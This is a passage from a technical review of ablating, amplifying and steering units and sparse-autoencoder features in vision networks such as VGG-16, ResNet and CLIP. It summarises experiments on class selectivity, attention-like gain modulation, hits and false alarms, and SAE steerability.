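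Redundancy is also a problem when ablating one unit at a time, because other units may make up for the loss, as in CLIP. In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) tested pairs of units in a digit classifier with only 30 hidden units, and found that removing two together did more damage than the two separate removals combined. The units also varied widely in importance. Removing one lowered overall accuracy by 44.5 points and nearly eliminated accuracy on four of the ten digits. Removing another lowered overall accuracy by 11.6 points, mostly because of errors on the digit 1, and four of the 20 units in the first hidden layer hardly mattered. One ablation lowered overall accuracy by 25.4 points but raised accuracy on the digit 5 by 5.7 points. These units had no labels, and a network this small has little room for redundancy, so single ablations in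 a large classifier should usually have much milder effects.

### Does a network need selective units at all?

Ablation can only show what happens to a network that learned to work with the unit in place. It cannot show whether the network had to learn such a unit to begin with. Leavitt and Morcos therefore changed the training. They added a term to the quantity that training minimises:

loss = classification error − α · (average selectivity of the units)

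A negative α penalises selective units and a positive α rewards them. For a ResNet18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, penalising selectivity raised test accuracy by more than 2%. A ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10 lost no accuracy when its average selectivity fell by a factor of about 2.5, and only about 2% when it fell by a factor of about 20. Rewarding selectivity made every network worse. The networks had not simply moved the selectivity from single units into combinations of units, because it had mostly fallen there too. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) reports a follow-up in which less selective networks also coped better with images corrupted in ways that might occur naturally.

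This is strong evidence that a classifier can do without units that each favour one class. It doesn't conflict with the ski resort experiment, because an existing classifier can depend heavily on a unit that a differently trained one wouldn't need.

The dispute over class selectivity also leaves open the possibility that texture detectors matter a great deal. A stripe detector may respond to zebras, tigers, deckchairs and shirts, so its class selectivity can be low however strongly it prefers stripes. Morcos and colleagues note that they did not examine selectivity for features. The nearest evidence is a 2018 study by Ukita, summarised by Leavitt and Morcos, in which ablating units with a strong preference for edges at a particular angle hurt accuracy more than ablating units with a weak preference. An edge is much closer to a texture than a class such as "ski resort" is, though it is not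 a repeated pattern.

### Are the units really detectors?

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, make the more basic objection that most units with object labels would be terrible at detecting the object. Their best example is a unit in one of AlexNet's later layers. It counts as a monarch butterfly detector by the usual standards, since 59 of the 60 ImageNet photographs that activate it most show monarchs and its selectivity index is 0.92. But the photographs included 1,241 correctly classified monarchs, so a threshold that passes only those top 60 photographs finds just 5% of the monarchs, and 72 monarchs do not activate the unit at all. At the lower threshold that best separates monarchs from everything else, over 99% of the photographs that pass show something else.

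The last figure sounds worse than it is, because monarchs made up only 0.17% of the photographs. A unit that responded to every monarch and to just 1% of the other pictures would still be wrong 85% of the time it responded. The monarchs that the unit missed are harder to explain. No unit measured in AlexNet's last three hidden layers ranked more than 8% of a class above every picture from other classes. The three units in VGG-16 and GoogLeNet with the highest Network Dissection scores for "bus" did no better.

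Gale and colleagues accept that ablating selective units tends to hurt the matching classes most. They think a unit selective for monarch butterflies, for example, responds to some unknown feature that is more common in monarchs than in other things. Ablating the unit then removes some of the evidence for "monarch", but we shouldn't expect it to remove the network's whole concept of a butterfly.

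This objection concerns object labels and may apply less to texture detectors. A unit that responded to a black-and-orange pattern every time would still look like a bad monarch detector, because other things have the pattern. Gale and colleagues also showed people images generated to activate each unit strongly, and asked whether the images had an object, animal or place in common. Only 4.3% of fifth-layer units got a "yes" from at least 80% of viewers. Viewers were told to answer "no" if the images shared just a colour, shape or texture, so the low figure does not count against texture units.

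### Ablating units by the words in their descriptions

One experiment did start from descriptions, including words for surface appearance. In *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, Hernandez and colleagues used MILAN to describe the units of a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet, then counted the nouns, verbs, adjectives and prepositions in each description. They ablated the units in order of each count, 2% at a time, and tested the network on ImageNet after every step. For comparison, they repeated the procedure five times in random order.

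Removing the units with the most adjectives in their descriptions first reduced accuracy much faster than removing units in random order or starting with those that had the most nouns. Units whose descriptions contained prepositions, which often describe where one thing lies relative to another, also mattered more than average. Units whose descriptions combined very different things, such as animals and vehicles, mattered less than randomly chosen ones.

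Adjectives such as "striped" and "furry" describe surface appearance, so this is some evidence that units for surface appearance matter a lot to the classifier's decisions. It is weak evidence about textures in particular, because many of the adjectives in MILAN's descriptions are about colour or form, as in "orange and red objects". The count also misses some texture detectors, because a unit described as "grates" or "fencing" has no adjective and would come late in the order.

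The units' position in the network could also explain part of the result. Units with many adjectives are most common in early layers, which all later layers depend on. ResNet18 has 64 units in its first convolutional layer and 512 in its last group of layers, and about half of the units in a random selection come from that last group. Ablating 20 of 64 early units could do far more damage than ablating 20 of 512 late ones, whatever the units respond to. A fairer test would compare texture detectors with random units from the same layer and use labels that separate "striped" from "red".

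### Can ablation remove texture and leave the object?

Even an important texture detector may be a bad target for steering if it also helps represent shape. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) looked for a way to split a layer's activations into two parts, one for content (objects, shapes and layout) and one for style (texture, colours and artistic rendering). They used the same scenes rendered in many artistic styles, so some pictures shared content and others shared style.

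They compared three kinds of split. The strictest could only sort the layer's units into groups. The next could first rotate the activations, which lets each part draw on all the units. The loosest could use almost any reversible linear mixture of the units. To test a split, they took a picture and found its 99 nearest neighbours in each part. If the style part really captures style, its neighbours should share the picture's style far more often than neighbours in the content part do. The ratio between those two shares is the style ratio, and the content ratio works the same way. A ratio of 1 means no separation. For Swin-Base, a transformer that computes self-attention within small windows of the picture, the results were:

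| Split | Style ratio | Content ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Units sorted into groups | 1.10 | 1.02 |
| Rotation | 7.2 | 2.6 |
| Reversible linear mixture | 16.1 | 5.3 |

The network thus separated style from content, but hardly at all into different units. If that also holds for decisions, ablating whole units in this layer could not remove texture without affecting objects, whichever units were chosen, but ablating a suitable mixture of units might. The loosest split also worked best in other transformers and in several convolutional networks, including VGG. In ResNets, no split was good at finding pictures of the same style.

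This result can be true even though Zhou and colleagues found that ablating a single unit in AlexNet did more class-specific damage than ablating a random direction. Saha and colleagues trained their directions to separate style from content, so units may be better targets than random directions but worse than directions trained for the purpose.

For the vision models, Saha and colleagues measured which pictures were neighbours, and left it to future work to test whether removing the content part harms object recognition while sparing judgements of texture. They did run ablations on small recurrent networks trained on simple cognitive tasks, where the success of unit ablation depended on the non-linearity. With softplus, a smoothed version of the rule that turns negative sums into zero, ablating groups of units could disrupt either of two tasks while largely sparing the other. With tanh,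 which allows negative outputs and levels off at both ends, ablating groups of units failed completely on the same pair of tasks, but ablating mixtures worked. AlexNet and VGG-16 use the rule that softplus smooths, which may be one reason ablating their units has such clear effects. The Swin-Base figures also come from the last layer before the class scores, whereas texture detectors tend to be in earlier layers.

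## Does amplifying matching units help a classifier find what it is told to look for?

Amplifying the units that respond to an object, such as a zebra, can help a classifier find one it would otherwise miss. This works well in cluttered pictures, provided the units are near the classifier's output and the amplification is moderate, but the classifier also reports more zebras that aren't there. The main experiments adjusted all the units in a layer according to the object category each one preferred, and one did the same for the angle of stripes. None of them singled out texture detectors.

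### The feature similarity gain model

The method comes from neuroscience. When a monkey attended to a direction of motion, neurons preferring that direction in a motion area of its brain responded about 7% more strongly, and neurons preferring the opposite direction responded more weakly by a similar amount. In the feature similarity gain model of Treue and Martinez-Trujillo, attention multiplies each neuron's response by a factor, raising or lowering it according to how well the neuron's preference matches the attended feature.

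Lindsay and Miller put this model into VGG-16 with the gain described earlier, g = 1 + β · f, where β is the strength. They calculated a unit's tuning f to each of 20 categories from 35 photographs per category:

f = (average response to the category − average response to all 700 photographs) / (standard deviation of the responses)

At β = 0.75, three units with tunings of 1.2, 0.1 and −0.5 would get gains of 1.9, 1.075 and 0.625. Tunings averaged 0.38 in absolute value, which accounts for the average change of 28.5% mentioned earlier (0.75 × 0.38). At β = 2, the unit with a tuning of −0.5 would get a gain of zero, so steering this strongly ablates some units while amplifying others.

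### Finding objects in cluttered pictures

VGG-16 recognises most single objects, so Lindsay and Miller tested it on harder pictures, made by overlaying two photographs at half strength each or by arranging four small ones in a 2 × 2 grid. They also replaced the network's final layer with 20 yes/no classifiers, one for each category, such as padlocks, artichokes or stone walls, and trained these on ordinary photographs. Each classifier then judged 150 of the harder pictures, half of which contained its category, so guessing would score 50%. The amplification favoured the classifier's category whether or not the picture contained it, so it could not reveal the correct answer.

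Without modulation, the classifiers scored 64.4% on overlaid pictures and 55.6% on grids. Modulating the last convolutional layer raised these scores by 18.8 and 22.8 percentage points, to about 83% and 78%. These are best-case figures, because Lindsay and Miller picked the strength that worked best for each category and layer. The improvement depended on the tuning, since scaling activity without regard to tuning did not help and reversing the sign of the tuning lowered accuracy. Multiplying activity in both directions generally worked better than adding to it or raising the preferred units without lowering the others, which suggests that part of the benefit comes from turning down units that respond to the other objects.

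An invented example shows how a gain can rescue a faint object. Suppose a yes/no zebra classifier computes

1.5 × stripes + 0.5 × mane − 3

and answers "yes" if the result is positive. A clear photograph of a zebra, with stripes at 2 and mane at 3, gives 1.5. If a second photograph on top of it halves both activations, the result is −0.75 and the classifier misses the zebra. A gain of 1.6 on the stripe unit raises the result to 0.15, and the classifier finds it.

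### Choosing the units to amplify

Modulation tended to help less in earlier layers, and modulating all the layers at once worked no better than modulating one. Lindsay and Miller attribute this to the loose match, described earlier, between a unit's tuning and its gradient, which measures how a small change in the unit's activity would affect the answer. Scaling units by their tuning therefore amplifies some that have no effect on the decision and some that count against it.

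To test this explanation, Lindsay and Miller set the gains using the gradient instead of the tuning. This worked significantly better in layers 5 to 8 for overlaid pictures and in layers 5 to 9 for grids. In the last layers, both methods reached the same peak. Knowing what a unit responds to is therefore enough to choose good gains close to the output, but not in the middle of the network, where many texture detectors are. Thorat, van Gerven and Peelen found something similar in their own small network (*The functional role of cue-driven feature-based feedback in object recognition*, 2019). Feedback trained to improve recognition differed from feedback based on tuning and worked better.

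Even the gradient can be a poor guide, because it describes only small changes. In the earlier example, the later unit adds the stripe and mane activations, subtracts 4 and outputs zero if the result is negative. With stripes at 2 and mane at 3, it outputs 1, and its gradient with respect to stripes is 1. Going by the gradient, ablating the stripe unit would lower the output by 2, but the output falls by only 1 because it stops at zero.

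In *Understanding the Effect of Visual Attention in CNNs*, Puhan and Priya (2026) measured how often such predictions fail. They trained versions of ResNet-18 on small photographs in 100 classes. In each version, a module in one of the network's four stages multiplied the activations by factors computed from the picture. For each test picture, they compared the actual change in the margin (the correct class's score minus its strongest rival's) with the change the gradient predicted.

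| Stage with the module | Correlation between predicted and actual change, SimAM module | The same, CBAM module |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.16 | −0.04 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With SimAM in the first stage, the multiplication made about 36% of the later activations switch between zero and non-zero, compared with 8% in the last stage. Each switch changes the gradient, so the original prediction no longer holds. These modules respond to the picture and not to a goal, so the results don't show whether a search would succeed. They do suggest that the effect of amplifying an early texture detector has to be measured, since neither the unit's label nor its gradient predicts it reliably. Even though the prediction was poor, the network with SimAM in the first stage was the most accurate of these versions, at 78.0%, compared with 76.9% without any module.

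### Searching for stripes at a given angle

Lindsay and Miller's closest experiment to texture was a search for striped gratings. They trained nine yes/no classifiers, one per angle, on gratings that filled the picture. Each test picture had two smaller gratings, with different angles and colours, in two of its quadrants, and the other two quadrants were black. Each classifier had to detect whether its angle was present.

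The classifier for vertical stripes scored 92% before amplification, probably because vertical lines are common in VGG-16's training photographs, so Lindsay and Miller left it out of the later comparisons. The others averaged about 60%. Scaling units by their tuning to the target angle raised accuracy by up to 14.4 points, to about 75%. The largest gain came from layer 10 of 13, even though units in the middle layers were the most sharply tuned to angle. As with objects, closeness to the output mattered more than the strength of the units' preferences. In the middle layers, scaling by gradients again worked better than scaling by tuning, but the difference was significant only in layer 7.

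This shows that amplifying units chosen for a simple surface property can help a network find that property. But every test picture contained stripes, so the network never had to tell striped things from plain ones, and a detector that responds to stripes at any angle would have been of little use. The gratings were also coarse. Each light-and-dark pair was 40 pixels wide, so a 112-pixel grating had fewer than three pairs and barely formed a repeated pattern.

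The best units to amplify also depend on the question. Using the same pictures, Lindsay and Miller calculated gradients for a second task, in which the network had to name the colour of the grating at a given angle. Both tasks involve looking for the same angle, so the tuning values are identical, but the gradients for the two tasks were uncorrelated or slightly negatively correlated. Identifying the colour of a striped shirt might therefore require amplifying different units from detecting the shirt.

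### Hits and false alarms

Amplification changes both the hit rate and the false alarm rate. The hit rate is how often the classifier reports the wanted thing when it is in the picture, and the false alarm rate is how often the classifier reports it when it is not. The gain of 1.6 that let the classifier detect the faint zebra would also raise the false alarm rate. For example, a photograph of a striped shirt, with stripes at 1.8 and no mane, originally gives 1.5 × 1.8 − 3 = −0.3, so the classifier correctly answers "no". With the gain, the result is 1.5 × 1.6 × 1.8 − 3 = 1.32, and the classifier reports a zebra.

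Lindsay and Miller found that moderate strengths in the last convolutional layer raised the hit rate considerably for most categories and the false alarm rate only a little. As the strength increased further, false alarms rose sharply until accuracy fell. The best strength in the later layers was around β = 0.75. In early layers, the two rates changed fairly haphazardly from one category to the next.

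Simply lowering the classifier's threshold for saying "yes" also produces more hits and more false alarms. To separate this from a real improvement, researchers use signal detection theory, which summarises the two rates in two other numbers. With z for the function that converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, these are

sensitivity d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

criterion c = −½ · [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

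Sensitivity measures how well the classifier separates pictures with the wanted thing from pictures without it. The criterion measures how reluctant it is to say "yes". The following invented figures show a typical course:

| Amplification | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Accuracy on a balanced test | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 5% | 62.5% | 1.12 | 1.08 |
| Moderate | 70% | 10% | 80% | 1.81 | 0.38 |
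| Strong | 90% | 60% | 65% | 1.03 | −0.77 |

Moderate amplification improves the separation and also makes the classifier more likely to output "yes". Strong amplification makes "yes" more likely still, but the separation becomes worse than with no amplification. Lindsay and Miller checked that the benefit was more than the effect of a lower threshold. Changing only the threshold of the yes/no classifiers gave a worse trade-off between hits and false alarms than varying the amplification strength in the last convolutional layer.

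They also measured criterion and sensitivity with the gratings, in a task where the network judged whether a given angle was present in a given quadrant. Amplifying units by angle lowered the criterion more than amplifying every unit in the correct quadrant, but amplifying the quadrant raised sensitivity more. They explain that amplifying by feature pushes the network's response to every picture towards the target feature, which amounts to lowering the threshold. If someone knows where to look, it may therefore be better to amplify the units for that location than to amplify a texture everywhere.

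People show a similar trade-off. In most of the experiments that Lindsay and Miller compared with their model, telling people what to look for raised both their hits and their false alarms. Matching four of these experiments required a strength of 0.37 in the model without specific advance information and 0.51 with it. At an average tuning of 0.38, the difference between these strengths changes activity by only about 5%.

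False alarms would be a bigger problem in practice than they appear in the balanced tests. Suppose only 10 of 10,000 photographs contain a zebra. At the rates in the table, moderate amplification would find four more zebras than no amplification, but it would also raise about 500 more false alarms. That might be acceptable if a person checks every report, but probably not if the classifier runs without human review.

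### Learning the gains by training

Luo, Roads and Love (2020), in *The Costs and Benefits of Goal-Directed Attention in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, learned the gains through training. They inserted 512 weights after the fourth block of VGG-16, one for each channel of its tenth convolutional layer. The weights started at 1 and could not go below zero. Unlike Lindsay and Miller, they kept the original 1,000 classes, so the target class still had to compete with all the others.

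Luo and colleagues trained only these weights. They set the strength of the modulation with a number α, multiplying the error on each training picture of the wanted class by α and the error on any other picture by (1 − α)/999. At α = 0.001, all the classes count equally. At α = 0.5, the wanted class counts as much as the other 999 together, and at α = 1 only the wanted class counts. They trained a separate set of weights for each of 200 classes at each of five strengths.

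They tested the weights on ordinary photographs, blends of two photographs, and natural adversarial images, which are unaltered photographs that networks tend to fail on, partly because they rely too much on colour, texture and background. Hits and false alarms both rose with α on all three. In the published version of *The Costs and Benefits*, sensitivity was highest at α = 0.5 for all three, and the difference from the next best strength was statistically significant, with t values over the 200 classes of 10.2 for ordinary photographs, 5.3 for blends and 4.4 for adversarial images. The average advantage, calculated by dividing each t value by the square root of 200, was 0.72, 0.37 and 0.31 standard deviations of the variation between classes, respectively. Relative to its size, the advantage therefore varied more from class to class for blends and adversarial images than for ordinary photographs.

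The best modulation strength also seems to depend on how many of the network's top choices count. In the published version, a hit or false alarm counted only if the wanted class was the network's first choice. In the earlier preprint, any of the first five choices counted, and sensitivity on the adversarial images peaked at α = 0.999. A system that shows a short list of answers may therefore benefit from stronger modulation than one that gives a single answer.

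Luo and colleagues compared their method with retraining the network's last layer, the usual way to adapt a network. At α = 0.5, their 512 channel weights gave higher sensitivity on all three kinds of picture than retraining the last layer's 4,096,000 weights. Luo and colleagues suggest that the last layer comes too late to change how the network represents the picture, while a change halfway through can still affect several later layers. This fits Lindsay and Miller's results if the middle layers are good places to intervene but the units' tuning is a poor basis for choosing their gains.

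One of Luo and colleagues' examples is a well-known photograph of a dalmatian on a speckled background, in which many people see no dog until someone tells them it is there. The unmodified network's first choice was "shower curtain", with a probability of 5%. With the weights for "dalmatian", it answered "dalmatian" with a probability of 55%. This is a single picture, and the weights favour that answer on every image, so the false alarm rate matters as much as this success. Training set more channels to zero as the strength rose, but Luo and colleagues did not label the channels, so the result does not show that training had found a detector for spots. They leave open whether the channels correspond to features that people would recognise. The weights also helped with the adversarial images, but without directly addressing the network's reliance on texture.

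### Multiplying and adding

A gain has no effect on a unit whose output is zero, so adding to the unit's input might seem more powerful. In *Modulation of early visual processing alleviates capacity limits in solving multiple tasks*, Thorat, Aldegheri and colleagues (2019) compared trained gains with trained biases, which are added before the non-linearity. Their networks had a single hidden layer and were trained to detect whether a picture showed a given object. The objects were handwritten digits and pixel-shuffled versions of them, so the pictures contained nothing like a natural texture. The network learned a separate set of gains and biases for each object, together with its ordinary weights.

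When Thorat and colleagues switched off the gains in the trained networks, accuracy fell by 43.0 points on average, compared with 3.9 points when they switched off the biases. But a network can still reach high accuracy with biases alone if it is trained that way. One of the networks reached 90.9% when trained with only biases, compared with 94.8% with only gains and 94.7% with both. They suggest that gains have a stronger effect during training, so a network with both comes to depend on gains. Like ablating units, switching off the gains shows only what the trained network relies on.

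The experiment also gives a reason to modulate early layers. Adjusting the pixels as well as the hidden layer helped most when the hidden layer was small and the number of objects was large. A small layer cannot pass on everything that might matter for 500 different objects, so it helps to select the relevant information before that layer. VGG-16 had learned to recognise objects without any modulation, so the weak effect of tuning in its early layers may be due more to adding gains after training than to a general limitation of early layers.

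### When the gains depend on the picture

In all these searches, each unit's gain was the same for every picture, so the zebra and the horse behind a striped fence, which had identical activations, could not get different labels. Later models compute the gains from both the picture and the goal. Their results look much better, but it is harder to say what amplifying features contributes.

In *A Neural Network Model of Spatial and Feature-Based Attention*, Hu and Jacobs (2025) used a small network that classified single handwritten digits with 92% accuracy. On pictures of two digits, one from 0 to 4 and one from 5 to 9, it named the wanted digit only 35.0% of the time. They then trained a second network that received the picture and the wanted digit's group. The second network produced a factor between 0 and 1 for every position in every map of the first network's second convolutional layer.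 This raised accuracy to 90.5% without changing the first network.

Because the factors lie between 0 and 1, this model can suppress units but can't amplify them beyond their normal output. The second network also receives the picture, so it can locate the wanted digit itself and suppress the other one. Hu and Jacobs got a similar result, 93.6%, when the second network received only whether the wanted digit was on the left or the right. The improvement may therefore come mostly from selecting a location rather than a feature.

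A cue can also inflate the results by revealing part of the answer. In *ExGate*, Son and Mishra (2018) trained one set of fixed factors for animals and another for vehicles, and applied them to the hidden units of a small network. Accuracy on ten classes rose from 44.9% to 50.0%, and the share of answers in the right group rose from 83.0% to 98.2%. But the test took the cue from the true label, so the cue always indicated the correct group. Ruling out every class in the other group would have raised the second figure to 100%, so a fair test would compare the factors with that rule.

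Salehi, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling attention and binding in the brain through bidirectional recurrent gating*, went further and trained the modulation together with the whole network. Their model processes a picture several times, and after each pass it computes maps that multiply its feature maps on the next pass. When told to find a named digit among others, it scored 83% on locating the digit (chance is 50%) and 89% on classifying it (chance is 10%). The classification score is less impressive than it sounds, because the prompt already named the digit. The researchers report that the model could also search for combinations of other attributes, such as colour and texture. Those searches are closer to "look for something striped" than any of the earlier experiments, but the 83% and 89% are for digits named by class. The model also learned to search this way during training,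 so its success does not show that amplifying the texture detectors of an ordinary classifier would have the same effect.

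## Are learned feature directions easier to steer than single neurons?

Polysemantic units, like the one that responded to both dog faces and cupcakes, are poorly suited to steering. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus et al., 2026) links such units to superposition. A network can represent more features than it has neurons if each feature is a direction across several neurons and the directions overlap slightly. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network meant to recover these directions so that people can steer them one at a time. In CLIP, SAEs have provided many more steerable features than there are steerable neurons, but mostly because an SAE has so many features. The average feature doesn't seem easier to steer than the average neuron.

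A direction can be a better target than a single neuron, as an invented layer with two neurons, A and B, shows. Suppose a striped shirt adds (4, 3) to their outputs and a cupcake adds (4, −3), so a picture with both gives (8, 0). Ablating A removes both the shirt and the cupcake, and ablating B does nothing. Subtracting (4, 3) instead leaves (4, −3), exactly what the cupcake produces alone. The two directions overlap slightly, so some false evidence for stripes remains. A later unit that detects stripes by computing 0.8A + 0.6B outputs 1.4 after the edit, compared with 5 for the shirt alone.

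### How an SAE finds and edits a feature

An SAE takes the list of numbers x that a layer computes for one token and describes it with a much longer list f, in which most entries are zero. In the version that Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, applied to vision transformers, the two steps are

f = ReLU(W₁(x − b) + c)

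x̂ = W₂f + b

ReLU turns negative values into zero, and training sets the weights W₁ and W₂ and the constants b and c. Each column of W₂ is the direction d of one feature, so the second step rebuilds x as a sum of directions: x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … Training minimises

(squared distance between x and x̂) + λ · (sum of the feature activations)

A larger λ leaves fewer features active but makes the rebuilt activations less accurate. A "top-k" SAE limits the number of active features directly by keeping the k largest feature activations and setting the rest to zero. Training needs images but no labels, so people have to work out afterwards what each feature responds to.

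To edit a feature, Stevens and colleagues first compute f and x̂ and record the error, x − x̂. They change one entry of f, rebuild the activations, add the error back, and let the network carry on from there. Everything except the edited feature cancels out, which leaves

x′ = x + (new activation − old activation) · d

Suppose the layer's output for the shirt and the cupcake is (8.3, 0.1), and the SAE reconstructs it as (8, 0). The stripe feature has direction (0.8, 0.6) and an activation of 5. Ablating it gives (8.3, 0.1) − 5 × (0.8, 0.6) = (4.3, −2.9), and doubling it gives (12.3, 3.1). Both edits leave the SAE's reconstruction error, (0.3, 0.1), unchanged.

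An SAE's training objective doesn't measure whether its features are meaningful to people. Chiaburu and colleagues compared common measures of an SAE's quality, such as how accurately it rebuilds activations and how much its directions overlap, with a more direct test in which a language model explains a feature from captions of the image patches that activate it, then uses the explanation to predict the feature's activation on other patches. The common measures did not correlate with one another or with the test results. A feature's label therefore needs checking as much as a neuron's.

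### Measuring steerability in CLIP

Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, measured how precisely SAE features can change CLIP's output. Their SAEs turned the 768 numbers that each token carries between layers into 49,152 features. A typical patch activated 300 to 700 features, a small share of the total but far more than the roughly 20 to 50 that a word fragment activated in the language model GPT-2.

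They had CLIP compare each image with 5,000 words, which gives a probability for every word. Then they set one feature to a fixed strength in every patch and recorded the new probabilities. With p for a word's probability before steering and p′ for its probability afterwards, the steerability of a feature is

S = average over images of [sum over words of (p′ − p)²]

If the original probabilities are spread thinly, a feature that moves all the probability to one word scores about 1. A feature that splits the probability equally between ten words scores 10 × 0.1² = 0.1. Joseph and colleagues used 0.1 as the threshold for "steerable".

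Of 12,000 features sampled from the last layer, 1,322 (11%) passed this threshold. About 100 moved all the probability to one concept, as the "dragon" feature did with the word "dragon". The "tree" and "apache" features had similar scores, but "tree" steered precisely to tree concepts, while "apache" spread its effect over helicopter-related words such as "aircraft", "aviation" and "rescue".

The score measures how concentrated a change is, but not whether the change makes sense. A feature that promotes "carrot" and "organization" equally scores 0.5, the same as one that promotes two kinds of tree. Joseph and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest a second measure, based on distances between words, but leave it to future work. The formula also counts lost probability. Lowering one word's probability from 0.4 to zero adds 0.16, so a feature could pass the threshold just by suppressing a confident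 answer. The score also doesn't compare the promoted words with the pictures that normally activate the feature, so a high score doesn't confirm the feature's label.

A feature's score also depends on the vocabulary. One feature did not consistently promote a single word, but the ten words it promoted most included "sand", "desert", "beach", "ground" and "floor". Joseph and colleagues think its true concept was missing from the list. That concept could well be a kind of surface. Textures may be especially likely to score low for this reason, since many of them have no common name.

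Joseph and colleagues measured these scores at a strength of 150 because going higher changed nothing. This plateau suggests that the model was far outside its normal range. CLIP compares only the directions of vectors, so once the added direction is much longer than everything else in the vector, extra length can't change the result and the original picture hardly matters. In a normal picture, hundreds of features contribute to each patch, and a single one is unlikely to dominate this much. Joseph and colleagues suggest that unnatural activations could explain why some features spread probability over hundreds of words. A score at strength 150 therefore shows which words a direction points to when little else affects the output. Doubling or ablating the same feature in an ordinary photograph could have a very different effect, or none.

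### More handles, not better ones

Joseph and colleagues also steered neurons directly. In a sample of 25% of the last layer, features reached about 11% of the vocabulary, or 550 words, and neurons reached about 1%, or 50 words. But the sample contained about 12,000 features and only 192 neurons, so it yielded roughly 4 or 5 words per 100 features and 26 words per 100 neurons. A larger set contains more duplicates, so this doesn't prove that neurons are better for steering, but it shows that the features' advantage comes from their number. About 10–15% of both features and neurons were steerable, and individual neurons could match the features' steering strength.

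The number of words a set covers still matters to someone looking for a particular one, because a set that covers 550 is more likely to include it than a set that covers 50. A larger set can also make suppression more selective, which Joseph and colleagues tried on features for hair colour, backgrounds and printed text.

However, the comparison apparently used the 768 numbers that pass from layer to layer as its "neurons" and left out the 3,072 neurons inside each MLP block. Those MLP neurons might reach more of the vocabulary.

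### Clear features are not always steerable

A neuron or feature is useful for steering only if it responds to something people can name and changes the output in the way its label suggests. In *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025) measured both properties for 65,536 SAE features in a larger CLIP model. For interpretability, they scored how well a feature's activations over many images matched CLIP's own ratings of the best-fitting concept in Broden, the list used for Network Dissection. For steerability, they set the feature to a high value and asked LLaVA, a model that connects CLIP's image network to a language model, to name the contents of a blank white image in one word. They then scored how close in meaning the answer was to the feature's label. Unlike the measure of Joseph and colleagues, this one checks the effect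 against the label.

| | Below-average steerability | Above-average steerability |
|---|---|---|
| **Below-average interpretability** | 36.3% | 25.0% |
| **Above-average interpretability** | 19.9% | 18.8% |

Only 18.8% of the features were above average in both interpretability and steerability, and the two properties were nearly unrelated. Among the more interpretable features, 49% had above-average steerability, compared with 41% of the less interpretable ones. A clear label is therefore weak evidence that a feature will steer the output. The table splits features at the averages, so it doesn't show how many are good enough for a given purpose.

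To improve on this, Kulkarni and colleagues built a concept-bottleneck SAE. They removed the features with the lowest combined scores, kept 30,000, and added one new unit for each concept on a user's list that the remaining features didn't cover. They trained the new units with three goals:

- The SAE should rebuild the original activations accurately, despite the missing features.
- Each new unit's activation should match CLIP's rating of its concept in the picture.
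- Running the rebuilt activations through the encoder again should give the same concepts.

Interpretability rose by 32.1% on average and steerability by 14.5%. Much of the improvement in steerability came from discarding features. In one LLaVA model, steerability averaged 0.144 for the discarded features, 0.263 for the retained features and 0.231 for the new units. The new units are still useful when someone needs a concept that the SAE failed to find, which happens often. The original SAE covered 96% of the Broden concepts, but only 55% and 73% of the concepts on two longer lists made for ImageNet.

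All these tests used generated text or images. Steering barely improved for the image generator, from 0.642 to 0.659 on one measure. Kulkarni and colleagues did not test classification, where the other features in a real photograph would compete with the steered one.

### Amplifying every active feature

The method VS2, from Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interpretability*, avoids the choice of a feature altogether. It amplifies whatever SAE features are active in each picture:

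1. Encode the final vector of CLIP's class token with a top-k SAE, which keeps 64 or 256 of its 3,072 features depending on the model.
2. Multiply the active features by a factor γ, rebuild the vector, and subtract the version rebuilt without amplification.
3. Add λ times this difference to the original vector, and rescale the result to the original length.

Before rescaling, this amounts to

x′ = x + λ(γ − 1)(x̂ − b)

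The constant b starts as the average vector of the training images and should stay close to it. VS2 therefore pushes each image's vector away from the average. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the best settings were γ = 1.5 and λ = 2.1. The factor λ(γ − 1) is then 1.05, which roughly doubles the vector's distance from the average.

The table gives accuracy in per cent for the smaller of the two main CLIP models. The "shared SAE" was trained on CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet and CUB-200 combined. The last column shows results with a fallback that switches steering off for some images.

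| Dataset | No steering | SAE trained on that dataset | Shared SAE | Shared SAE with fallback (images steered) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 61.1 | 64.5 | 64.6 | 64.6 (100%) |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 56.6 | 58.1 | 59.7 | 58.7 (98.6%) |
| CUB-200 (birds) | 51.8 | 52.7 | 48.8 | 51.8 (0.6%) |
| Aircraft | 24.9 | 27.7 | 18.6 | 24.9 (0.1%) |
| Food101 | 80.7 | 81.2 | 81.1 | 80.7 (0.9%) |
| Flower102 | 63.7 | 64.8 | 64.1 | 64.3 (22.7%) |
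| Caltech101 (objects) | 78.5 | 81.0 | 79.7 | 78.8 (23.8%) |
| SUN (scenes) | 51.8 | 54.8 | 45.8 | 51.9 (7.0%) |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 31.6 | 34.7 | 30.8 | 31.6 (85.5%) |

With an SAE trained on unlabelled pictures from the same dataset, accuracy rose by 0.5 to 3.5 percentage points across all nine datasets. The larger model gained 4.1 points on CIFAR-100. Keeping the original vector was essential, because accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet fell from 56.6% to 36.3% when Chatzoudis and colleagues replaced it with the SAE's reconstruction and did no steering.

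These gains are weak evidence that separate features are useful. If the SAE rebuilt every vector perfectly (x̂ = x), VS2 would need only the average image, which can be computed without an SAE. Chatzoudis and colleagues don't report this simpler method as a baseline, so it is unclear how much the SAE contributes.

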